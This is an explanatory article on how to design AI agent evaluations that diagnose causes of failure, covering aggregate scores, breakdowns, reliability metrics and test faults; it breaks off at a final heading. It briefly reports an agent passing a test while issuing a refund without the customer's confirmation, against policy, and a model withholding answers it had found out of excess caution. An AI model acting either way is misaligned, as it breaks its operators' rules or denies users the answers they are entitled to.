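# Designing agent evaluations that reveal causes of failure and guide improvement

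## What an agent benchmark score records and what it discards

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. It might fix a bug in a code repository, change an airline booking or search the web for an obscure fact. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. They usually publish one number per agent, the share of tasks it completed. This number is fine for ranking agents but much less helpful for improving one, because every failed task counts as zero, whatever the cause. Diagnostic evaluation is the attempt to find out in which settings an agent fails, at which step, and what was at fault, which is not always the agent.

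### One task from prompt to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in two simulated businesses, a shop and an airline. In one shop task, a customer called Mei Davis has received her order and wants to return a steel water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she will choose whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. A second language model plays Mei from written instructions that the agent never sees. The instructions also describe her as sad, in debt and "very brief".

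The agent gets a policy document, 15 tools (most of them for reading or changing the shop's database) and Mei's messages. In a typical good attempt, the agent asks who she is, looks up her account and her order, and checks the policy. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. The agent works out that the return is worth $54.04 to her and the exchange $41.64, gives her both figures, waits for her to confirm, and calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. Mei has nothing more to ask, and the conversation ends.

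The language model only writes text. The code around it, called the harness or scaffold, builds each prompt, runs the tool calls, keeps the conversation in memory and stops the attempt after 30 actions. The shop, with its database and tools, is the environment. One attempt at one task is a run, and the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and results is its trace. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript". It also points out that testing an agent means testing a harness and a model together, so the score applies to the combination.

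The grader comes last and can be a program, a person or another model. In τ-bench it is a program that compares the final database with the one correct outcome and searches the agent's replies for "54.04" and "41.64". Each check yields 1 or 0, and the grader multiplies the two results, so the run fails if either check fails.

A failed run scores 0 whether the agent exchanged the bed and chair when it should have returned the bottle, refunded the wrong card, used up its 30 actions looking for the order, or did everything else right but forgot to mention the $41.64. A pass loses information too. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could issue the refund without asking Mei to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still score 1.

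Agents with low scores may also fail in different ways. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark made from scientific codebases, compared the failures of weak agents. The agent running on the model Qwen exhausted its budget on 37.3% of attempts, and its failed attempts averaged 48.5 minutes. The agent running on Haiku never exhausted its budget, and its failed attempts averaged 7.7 minutes, but on 74.9% of attempts it returned work no better than the starting point. A developer would presumably want to treat these two agents differently.

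### Many profiles, one score

Most benchmarks span several environments, or several kinds of task within one. Write pₑ for the agent's success rate in environment e and wₑ for the weight that the benchmark gives it, with the weights adding up to 1. The aggregate score is then

S = Σₑ wₑ pₑ

that is, multiply each success rate by its weight and add up the products. Here are two invented agents in three equally weighted environments, plus a second version of agent A.

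| | Code repository | Website | Simulated shop | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent A after a fix | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Agents A and B have the same overall score but need different work. A's developer should find out what makes the shop harder for A than the other environments. B has no weak environment, so its developer would do better to look for something that all three share, such as the way the harness handles long conversations.

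The third row shows a worse problem. The developer of A made a change that gained 10 points in the shop and lost 10 in the repository, so S stayed the same. The developer may have told the agent to confirm every action before taking it, which suits customers in the shop but stalls the agent in the repository because it has nobody to ask there. Going by S alone, the developer would conclude that the new instruction did nothing and discard it, when it would make more sense to keep it for the shop. Anthropic describes a real version of this trade-off. A team that tests only whether its agent searches the web when it should can end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

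With equal weights, any three success rates that add up to 180 give S = 60. Even if each rate must be a multiple of 10, 82 different profiles give this score. In general, a score over k environments places one constraint on the k success rates, leaving k − 1 degrees of freedom.

The average also depends on the weights someone chose. On τ-bench in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61.2% of shop tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Yao and colleagues weighted the two businesses equally and reported an average of 48.2%. But the shop has 115 tasks and the airline 50, so weighting by task would have given about 53.3% for the same runs. In the same results, two models from the French company Mistral had opposite strengths but averages within two points of each other. Mistral Large scored 30.7% in the shop and 22.4% at the airline, while Mixtral 8x22B scored 17.7% and 31.6%.

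Newer results also show how an average can hide differences between domains. In 2026, *𝜏-knowledge*, from Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reported that the best models scored above 80% on airline, retail and telecom tasks, while the leader on a new banking domain scored 37.4%. An equally weighted average of 80, 80, 80 and 37.4 is about 69, which doesn't describe performance in any of the four domains. Composite indices of model ability have the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each. Raschka (2026) lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 on that index and category scores of 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7.

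pₑ is also an average, so the same argument applies within each environment. A 60% success rate in one environment can mean that the agent always passes 60% of the tasks and never passes the others, or that it passes each task on 60% of tries. If a task counts as passed only when all eight tries succeed, the first agent still scores 60%, while the second scores 0.6⁸, or under 2%. GPT-4o's shop result lay between these extremes, at above 60% on a single try and below 25% on eight in a row.

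### Actionable results and rival causes

A result is actionable if a different result would have led the developer to try a different fix next. By that standard, S = 60 is rarely actionable. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), written from inside Google, describes how teams typically run a large benchmark, watch the composite score move by a few points, "and have no idea why it changed".

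The profile 90, 60, 30 is somewhat better because it directs the developer's attention to the shop, but it doesn't identify what to change there. How useful a result is also depends on who gets it. A team that rents its model from another company cannot retrain it, so knowing about a weakness in the model helps only if the team can switch models or work around the problem.

A single failed run usually has several possible explanations, and they call for different repairs. For Mei's task the list might look like this.

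| Cause | How it could produce the zero | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It misjudges which option saves more and makes the exchange | Better model, prompt or training |
| Harness | It trims the policy out of a long prompt, and the one-change rule with it | Memory handling |
| Tools | The order lookup returns an old price | The tool or its data |
| Task wording | The instructions leave the refund method open, so "Mei" picks a different one each time | The task |
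| Grader | The agent writes "41 dollars and 64 cents" and the text search misses it | The grader |
| Infrastructure | The server runs out of memory halfway through | Rerun on a sound machine |
| Chance | The same agent passes on the next attempt | Perhaps none; run it more often |

These examples are made up, but all of the causes occur in practice. When Yao and colleagues read through 40 failed shop runs, they traced 4 to typos or ambiguity in the customer's instructions and 36 to the agent. In *τ-Voice*, a later version of the benchmark for spoken conversation, the agent's own behaviour accounted for 79–90% of failures, and the rest had other causes. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline policy and got the customer a better deal than the task's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the run as a failure. Anthropic also warns that a shortage of memory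 on the test machine can make many runs fail at once, which then look like many separate mistakes by the agent. Chance also has a considerable effect. In *ScienceIDE*, 28% of model-task pairs had both a pass and a fail within the first three attempts.

A failure often has more than one cause. *AgentCheck* (2026) fed five agents identical faulty tool results, and they did worst on faults that carry no error message, such as stale, contradictory or empty data. When asked for India's current population, three of the five passed on an injected figure from the 2011 census, while the other two noticed the year and gave the latest number. Fixing either the tool or the model would have prevented the error, so it seems pointless to insist on attributing it to only one of them.

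Successes need as much scrutiny as failures. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model seemed clearly better at database questions. The model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared after an engineer repaired the harness, so much of the score difference had come from avoiding the defect rather than from being better at database questions.

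### Earlier forms of the complaint

Criticism of single scores predates today's agents. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers reduce performance to a few aggregate figures, which makes it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation. They added that researchers rarely release the results for individual test items, which others would need to break those figures down. The article cites an analysis in which only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results.

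The best-known example in the article by Burnell and colleagues is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. They add that testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would raise its accuracy sharply. They also point out that a total score depends on how tasks are weighted. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, gave a sports quiz as much influence on the total as a test of causal reasoning.

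They propose breaking results down by features likely to affect performance, building benchmarks that deliberately vary those features, releasing the result for every item (including the trace, where there is one), and releasing the items with their labels. Agent research has since made some progress on releasing results. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) used ten public agent benchmarks, each with pass-or-fail results on every task for between 12 and 101 agents. Such results are enough to compute a profile like those above, but not to explain it.

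Work on explaining agent failures has progressed more slowly than work on scoring agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) observes that most agent benchmarks report success rates, but fewer attribute failures in a way that allows comparison across domains. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers and finds that reported gains often hide failure modes that recur across unrelated benchmarks. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) makes a milder and probably fairer criticism, that the usual metrics are incomplete when used alone but not wrong.

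Whether this matters outside research papers depends on how people use scores. For *More than Marketing*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product development and policy who had used benchmarks or decided against using them. All of them compared models by benchmark, but few based decisions on scores, and a bad score was more likely to block a model's release than a good score was to secure it. One software developer had seen colleagues make small code changes because of benchmarks but had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of one.

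Another interviewee, who builds internal evaluations, said that when a score drops, the team starts debugging and may find a mistake or roll back a change. The score showed that something might be wrong, but people looked for the cause by other means. This interviewee's team avoids reporting a single figure because one measure tends to rise as another falls. Developers resent this, although a single figure helps them least: "They just want a single number to optimize." The nineteen interviewees were all in the United States and some were recruited through acquaintances, so the interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. Most of the discussion was also about models rather than agents.

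### What the single number does well

An aggregate score is useful because it is easy to produce and compare. Once a program can grade the runs, nobody has to read a trace, agree on categories of error or argue about which step went wrong. Artificial Analysis tests every model under the same conditions and combines the results with the same published weights, so totals from the same version of its index can be compared directly.

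Fixed weights also make cherry-picking hard, which may be the strongest argument for aggregates. If two equally able agents are compared on 20 independent slices (subsets of tasks that share some property), then, ignoring ties, each will win at least one slice in all but about one case in 500,000. Its maker can then advertise that slice. Publishing the weights of a total before the test removes that choice. The total also varies less by chance. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the standard error is about 3 percentage points on 300 independent tasks and about 9 on a slice of 30, so a good deal of an agent's apparent strengths and weaknesses can be noise.

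Aggregate scores can also remain informative when some individual verdicts are wrong. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade its tests, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same, presumably because the old graders had been too harsh on all the systems tested. Anyone who examined individual failures under the old graders would have been misled by some of them.

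All this can be enough for a buyer choosing between finished products, who cannot repair the agent and needs to know how often it will fail on the buyer's own mix of work, not why. If the weights match that mix, S is the expected success rate. If they do not, the buyer needs the success rates by environment to reweight them (a shop should choose agent B, which scores 60, over agent A, which scores 30). The buyer also has to consider cost and speed, which S does not measure. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* notes that some models reach similar accuracy while taking nine times as long.

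Tracking progress over years practically requires an aggregate score. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI trends, combines many benchmarks into one index because, it explains, single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used this index to find that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, which even detailed failure reports would not have revealed.

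Developers also need the total, but later in the work. Mullen and Gunderman recommend small tests of particular behaviours for day-to-day changes and keep the large end-to-end benchmarks alongside them. Agent A's developer can see from the breakdown by environment that the fix helped in the shop and hurt in the repository, but needs S, or a similar measure, to establish that the agent as a whole is no better than before.

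## Breaking results down by environment, task type and skill

A developer can break down benchmark results by environment, task length or required skill, and most benchmarks already contain enough information to try several of these breakdowns. It is harder to choose breakdowns that would change what the developer does next, and to have enough tasks in each group to trust its score.

### Environments

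*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments when most agent benchmarks had one. The models worked at a Linux command line, queried a database and a knowledge graph, played a card game, solved lateral thinking puzzles, did chores in a simulated household, shopped online and browsed websites.

The environments use different measures, such as the success rate for chores and the share of the hidden plot guessed for puzzles. Average scores ranged from 3.5 for the puzzles to 30.7 for the shop, so a plain average would have depended mostly on the shop. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each environment by the inverse of its average score, so an extra point on the puzzles adds almost nine times as much to the total as an extra point in the shop. This stops one environment from dominating, but it makes the total depend on which 27 models were tested.

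Liu and colleagues also recorded how each run ended. A run could exceed the model's context limit, break the required output format, choose an invalid action, run out of turns or finish normally. A program can collect this without anyone reading a trace, and it is often the useful breakdown that takes the least work. If most failed database runs end in format errors, the developer can try a clearer example in the prompt or a less strict parser. The developer learns much less if they finish normally with a wrong answer.

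### Partial progress

On hard tasks, nearly every agent may score close to zero in every environment, which leaves nothing to compare. In *AgentBoard*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) divided tasks into subgoals by hand and gave partial credit for each subgoal the agent reached. Putting a clean egg in the microwave, for example, has four subgoals: open the fridge, take the egg, wash it and put it in the microwave. An agent that only opens the fridge gets 0.25.

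For a task with K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is

rₜ = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ)

where f is 1 if the state sᵢ satisfies subgoal gₖ and 0 otherwise. Taking the maximum means that the agent keeps its credit if it later undoes its work. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues compared the current table with the finished one directly.

To check the progress rate, four of the paper's authors rated 60 traces in each of eight environments without seeing the automatic scores. Their average rating had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate in every environment. This is reassuring, although outside raters would have been a stronger test.

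Progress rates can distinguish failures that need different fixes. On tasks that involve looking up information with tools, CodeLlama-34b made more progress than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% against 52.5%) but completed fewer tasks (13.3% against 25.0%). Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" action. A developer who saw only the success rates might have looked for a better model, when a reminder in the prompt or a change to the harness could have been enough.

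Breaking results down by environment also revealed differences hidden by the average. Across all nine environments, xLAM-70b and Llama3-70b had almost the same average success rate, 20.4% and 20.2%. But xLAM completed 42.5% of tasks in the household environment, compared with 12.7% for Llama3, while Llama3 completed 30.0% of tasks involving to-do lists and spreadsheets, compared with 7.5% for xLAM.

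Ma and colleagues also split tasks by their number of subgoals. In the three simulated physical environments, GPT-4's success rate fell from 85.0% on easy tasks to 24.9% on hard ones. Its progress rate fell less, from 90.6% to 57.4%, so it still got more than halfway through the hard tasks. Most open-weight models stopped making progress after about six steps, so it may be worth checking how they handle a growing history.

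Partial credit has drawbacks, though. Someone has to write the subgoals, and Ma and colleagues had to edit about 5% of the original problems so that each had only one valid sequence. Subgoals also count equally however hard they are, so an agent that scores 75% on a task with four subgoals may have completed the three easy ones and still be far from finishing.

Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, adapted the idea to conversations. They write subgoals as plain sentences, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and a language model judges whether the agent met each one. They also run the same task with simulated expert and non-expert users, so that a difference in scores reflects the user and not the task. They measure efficiency as final progress divided by the number of turns or, when early progress matters, as the area under the curve of progress over time.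 Two agents that both finish in four turns tie on progress per turn, but the one that was half done after the first turn may have the larger area.

### Required skills

An environment usually demands several skills at once. A shopping agent has to search, read, remember what the customer wanted and know when to stop, and a low score does not show which of these skills failed. Breaking results down by skill is meant to get closer to the cause, but someone has to decide which skills each task needs.

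Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, automated that decision. Their method starts with a benchmark and a model's result on every item, then proceeds as follows:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each item tests, leaving out the item's particular content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills lie close together.
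3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, divides each group again, and continues until every item stands alone.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups beneath it.

The result is a tree of skills, from broad to narrow. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of problems in the group about counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% in the group about applying trigonometry to geometric figures.

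To find weaknesses, the method works down the tree from the top, testing whether each group's success rate is significantly below a threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 50%, the success rate in a group of 20 items is significantly below it at the usual 5% level if the model solves 5 of them (p ≈ 0.02), but not if it solves 6 (p ≈ 0.06). The method reports a group only if all its sufficiently large subgroups also fall below the threshold. Otherwise it might report "algebra" as a weakness when the model does well at arithmetic and badly only at abstract algebra.

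Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on invented results in which they had planted known weaknesses. This is a good check because nobody knows all of a real model's weaknesses. On MATH and a collection of chatbot conversations, the method found weaknesses more precisely and completely than earlier methods. But neither dataset contains agent runs. The method also gives each item only one place in the tree, which suits a maths problem better than a two-hour coding task.

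*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) introduces ADeLe, which lets one task count toward several skills. A language model rates each task on 18 scales, covering demands such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields. The evaluator then builds an ability profile for the model being tested by estimating, on each scale, the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. This method seems to suit agent tasks better, but it cannot easily separate the effects of two demands that always rise together.

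### A slice that points to a remedy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives a good example of a breakdown that developers can act on. Its 544 questions are easy for people and are grouped into 136 families of four close variants, with each family meant to test a single skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%).

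One of the language models under test assigned those causes. A second model from another company chose the same cause in 84% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.81. The 73% also depends on the mix of questions. Images appear in 58% of them, and a benchmark with fewer images would have produced a smaller share.

Varying how long the models reasoned before answering gave the more useful result. Kelly and colleagues used a strict score, the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of a family's four questions four times. Moving Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised this score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Its average reasoning grew from 29 to 6,616 tokens.

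So a developer whose agent keeps misreading screenshots would probably do better to switch to a model with better vision, or give the agent the page's text, than to use longer reasoning. The test used single questions without tools, so a tool that crops or enlarges the image might still help.

### Consistency and robustness

Evaluators can also run the same tasks in different ways and compare the results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics for how reliably an agent behaves, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

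| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the average edit distance between runs' action sequences |
| | Resources | e to the power −v, where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar measures |
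| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with faulty tools ÷ normal success rate, at most 1 |
| | Environment | The same ratio with changed field names and data formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
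| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity (0.25, 0.5 or 1) over tasks with a violation |

An agent that passes the same 60% of tasks on every run has an outcome consistency of 1. An agent that passes each task on 60% of runs has the same average score, but its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The first agent's developer should look at the tasks it never solves, while the second agent's developer should look for what varies between runs.

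Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research-style questions for general assistants, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran every task five times and reworded each instruction five ways. They also injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked agents to rate their own confidence afterwards.

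Reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Most handled faulty tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, but discrimination did not improve noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. A developer who sees such a profile could test more phrasings of instructions before adding more error handling.

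Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. But (2p − 1)² is also 1 for an agent that fails every task every time, so part of the smaller models' advantage may come from failing the same tasks every time. The study also used one harness per benchmark, and a profile may not carry over to other tasks. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* reports that the same agent's scores on these dimensions vary substantially between benchmarks.

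Rabanser and colleagues also average consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score, which brings back the weighting problem. They leave safety out because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a high average.

Repeating each question can also show whether an agent lacks a skill or applies it unreliably. Kelly and colleagues found that roughly half of the shortfall on their strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Retrying or voting over several answers might help with the second group, but not with questions a model never answers correctly.

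### How runs unfold

A trace contains much that the outcome and the task's labels miss. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, in which five combinations of model and harness each attempted 500 real software issues once. Hidden tests decide whether the agent's code change works. A program sorted the actions in each trace into nine types, such as reading a file, searching or running a command, and recorded whether each action succeeded, failed or was later undone.

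Two of the five settings used the OpenCode harness and had nearly identical success rates, 71.4% with the model Opus 4.6 and 71.6% with GLM-5. The median run took 17 steps with Opus and 33 with GLM. About 4% of Opus's actions failed, compared with 8% of GLM's.

Comparing the same model across harnesses shows how the harness affects results. GPT-5.4 solved 78.4% of issues in the Codex harness and 64.2% in OpenCode. Its actions also failed more often in OpenCode (17.6%) than in Codex (8.0%). Those failed actions are an obvious thing to investigate first, though they may not have caused the lower score.

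Shu and colleagues also defined patterns that might signal trouble. The clearest was the search loop, which they defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. Search loops appeared in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. Given the overall success rate of about 73%, these figures imply that roughly 34% of runs with a search loop failed, compared with 22% of runs without one. Stopping every agent that enters a search loop would therefore be a bad idea, because most of those runs succeeded.

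Agents skipped a final test slightly more often in successful runs (63.2%) than in failed ones (58.2%), so this intuitive warning sign did not help identify failures. Comparing which files two agents opened helped little, because successful runs can also open different files. Comparing which functions they edited was more informative, and the median failed run diverged from a successful one about 20 steps before the failed run ended.

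Search loops appeared in 34.2% of runs on easy issues and 67.6% of runs on hard ones. Runs on hard issues also fail more often, so difficulty alone may explain part of the link between loops and failure.

### When pooled results point the wrong way

Uneven difficulty can even reverse a comparison. Suppose that two agents have each attempted 100 tasks, but not the same ones.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
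|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Agent Y | 68 of 80 (85%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Agent X does better than agent Y on both easy and hard tasks, yet Y leads by 24 points overall because 80 of its tasks were easy, an example of Simpson's paradox. Giving easy and hard tasks equal weight puts X ahead, by 65% to 57.5%.

The reversal cannot happen when both agents attempt every task on a fixed benchmark, because each slice then has the same weight in both agents' overall scores. It can happen in records of real use, where customers may bring their hardest problems to the agent they trust most, and in benchmark results that leave out crashed or unfinished runs.

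Slicing results by a property that depends on what the agent did can create a similar problem. Failed coding runs tend to be longer, so comparing two agents on runs over 50 steps compares them on different tasks. An agent that gives up early on hard tasks would look better because the slice leaves out those failures. Slicing by properties known before the run starts, such as the environment or a person's estimate of the time needed, avoids this.

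X's lead may also be due to chance. The margin of error is about 15 points for its 5-point lead on easy tasks and about 23 points for its 10-point lead on hard tasks.

### The statistical price of detail

For an agent that passes a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points for 400 tasks, 10 for 100 and 22 for 20. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. The test slices in AgentBench ranged from 300 database tasks to 20 card games, so a difference that would be convincing on the database tasks could easily be noise on the card games.

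The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives an agent that passes 20 out of 20 tasks a margin of zero, even though the agent could still fail other tasks. The Wilson interval, which Kelly and colleagues used for scores of 100%, is about 84% to 100% in this case.

Running each task several times reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs of the same task. With n tasks and K runs of each, the squared standard error of the success rate is (B + W/K)/n, where B is the variance between tasks' true success rates and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, running each task five times instead of once cuts the margin of error from 22 points to 10. If it always passes half of the tasks and always fails the rest, the margin stays at 22 points regardless of the number of runs. More runs measure the agent's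 success on these 20 tasks more precisely, but the developer needs new tasks to learn how it would do on others like them.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. If twenty bugs come from one code repository, a single misunderstanding of the code could affect them all, so they count as fewer than twenty independent tests of debugging. When n tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tasks is about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The correlation within Kelly and colleagues' four-question families was between 0.09 and 0.20 for the top 12 models, so their 544 questions were worth roughly 340 to 430 independent ones. They therefore resampled whole families when estimating uncertainty. The best model's strict score on reasoning and language was 88.9%, with a wide interval of 72.2% to 100% because that slice has only 18 families.

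The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of slices tested. If an agent is equally good at everything and a developer tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significantly weak is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests controls this risk but also misses many real weaknesses. EvalTree doesn't make this correction and suggests accounting for multiple tests when choosing the threshold. A developer would probably do better to treat the weaknesses it finds as candidates and check the interesting ones on fresh tasks.

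Even a real weakness usually looks worse than it is when a developer picks out the lowest score from a long list, since bad luck helped to put it there. Partial pooling corrects for this by pulling each slice toward the overall average, and it pulls small slices furthest:

estimate = w × slice score + (1 − w) × overall score, with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true success rates between slices, and σ² is the variance of a single result. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks overall but only 30% in one slice, and τ is 10 percentage points. With 20 tasks in that slice, w is about 0.45 and the estimate is 46%. With 400 tasks, w is 0.94 and the estimate is 32%. The method assumes that the developer has no prior reason to expect a particular slice to differ from the rest. If the developer already knows that the login page is broken, pulling the score for login tasks toward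 the average makes no sense.

### Does one general factor explain most of it?

A sceptic might say that all this detail adds little, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, expresses this idea as a formula. It gives each agent one ability θ and each task a difficulty b and a sharpness a, and sets the probability of success to

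P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If this model fit perfectly, θ and the task difficulties would predict an agent's score on any slice, apart from chance variation. Kelly and colleagues used a model of this kind to pick a small public sample of their questions, and results on that sample had a rank correlation of 0.97 with results on the full set.

There is good evidence for a strong general factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that one dimension of general capability dominated scores across many benchmarks, and that a second dimension separated models that are relatively good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics. In Kelly and colleagues' results, strict scores on mathematics and vision correlate at about 0.87 across all 18 models.

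But the correlation falls to about 0.73 among the top nine models, and individual exceptions can be large. Gemini 4 Hydrogen and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 93.3% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but they scored 47.9% and 67.9%, respectively, on vision.

General ability leaves more of the variation in agent results unexplained. A rough calculation from AgentBoard's published progress rates for 19 models first subtracts each environment's average to remove differences in difficulty. Each model's own average then explains about 61% of the remaining variation, or about 49% without GPT-4, which was far ahead of the other models. Some of the rest must be chance, and these are old models, but general ability seems to explain less when the models are closer together. Developers often compare two versions of the same agent, which are closer still.

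The objection also confuses differences between models with differences between tasks. A general factor describes how models differ, but a developer mostly needs to know how one agent's results vary across tasks. If every model were equally bad at counting objects, counting wouldn't explain any of the differences between models, but it would still be a major cause of failure for each of them.

The general factor is still useful as a baseline for interpreting a profile. In Ma and colleagues' results, xLAM-70b averaged about 4 points above the mean for all models, so with no particular strengths or weaknesses it should have scored about 4 points above the mean in every environment. Its progress rate was 22 points above that baseline in the household environment and 23 points below it on to-do lists and spreadsheets. Hard tasks alone therefore don't explain the spreadsheet result, and xLAM's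 developers would have good reason to start there.

The same calculation puts Gemini 1.5 Flash about 14 points below expectation in a simulated science laboratory. But Ma and colleagues note that strict content screening may have lowered the model's scores, so its developers would need to rule that out before concluding that the model is bad at science.

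## Separating the agent's failures from faults in the test

A run can fail for many reasons other than a mistake by the agent, such as a strict content filter. Developers should look for such cases before they sort failures by cause, because labellers assume at that stage that the agent did something wrong. A labeller can usually find a mistake somewhere in the trace of a failed run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that agents on two scientific computing benchmarks made at least one failed tool call in almost every run, even when they solved the task. If the grader was at fault, a labeller may blame one of these harmless errors, and the developer will then fix something that never caused a failure. Some error taxonomies have a category for system failures, but a labeller can only use it if the trace shows the fault.

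*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task should measure. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Either condition can fail in both directions, so a faulty test can make an agent look better or worse than it is.

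### Impossible and ambiguous tasks

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. After OSWorld's release, those sites changed their layouts, addresses and functions, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score in that section by 28 percentage points for UI-TARS, then the best open agent on OSWorld. A developer who attributed those failures to the agent might have trained it on more web browsing.

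Ambiguity can come from the harness as well as the task. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, includes an instruction to return a blank answer if the agent cannot find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that their harness contained a conflicting instruction to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models therefore wrote an explanation of why they were abstaining, which the grader treated as a wrong answer. Deleting one of the two instructions would fix this.

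A related case is harder to classify. AssistantBench also tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld an answer even after finding the right information, because it was unsure whether it had enough. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to improve the benchmark, but a developer whose customers want answers might reasonably count it as the agent's failure.

Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, to show that the task is possible. They also suggest checking trial runs for odd patterns. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible. If agents succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

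### Graders that reject correct work

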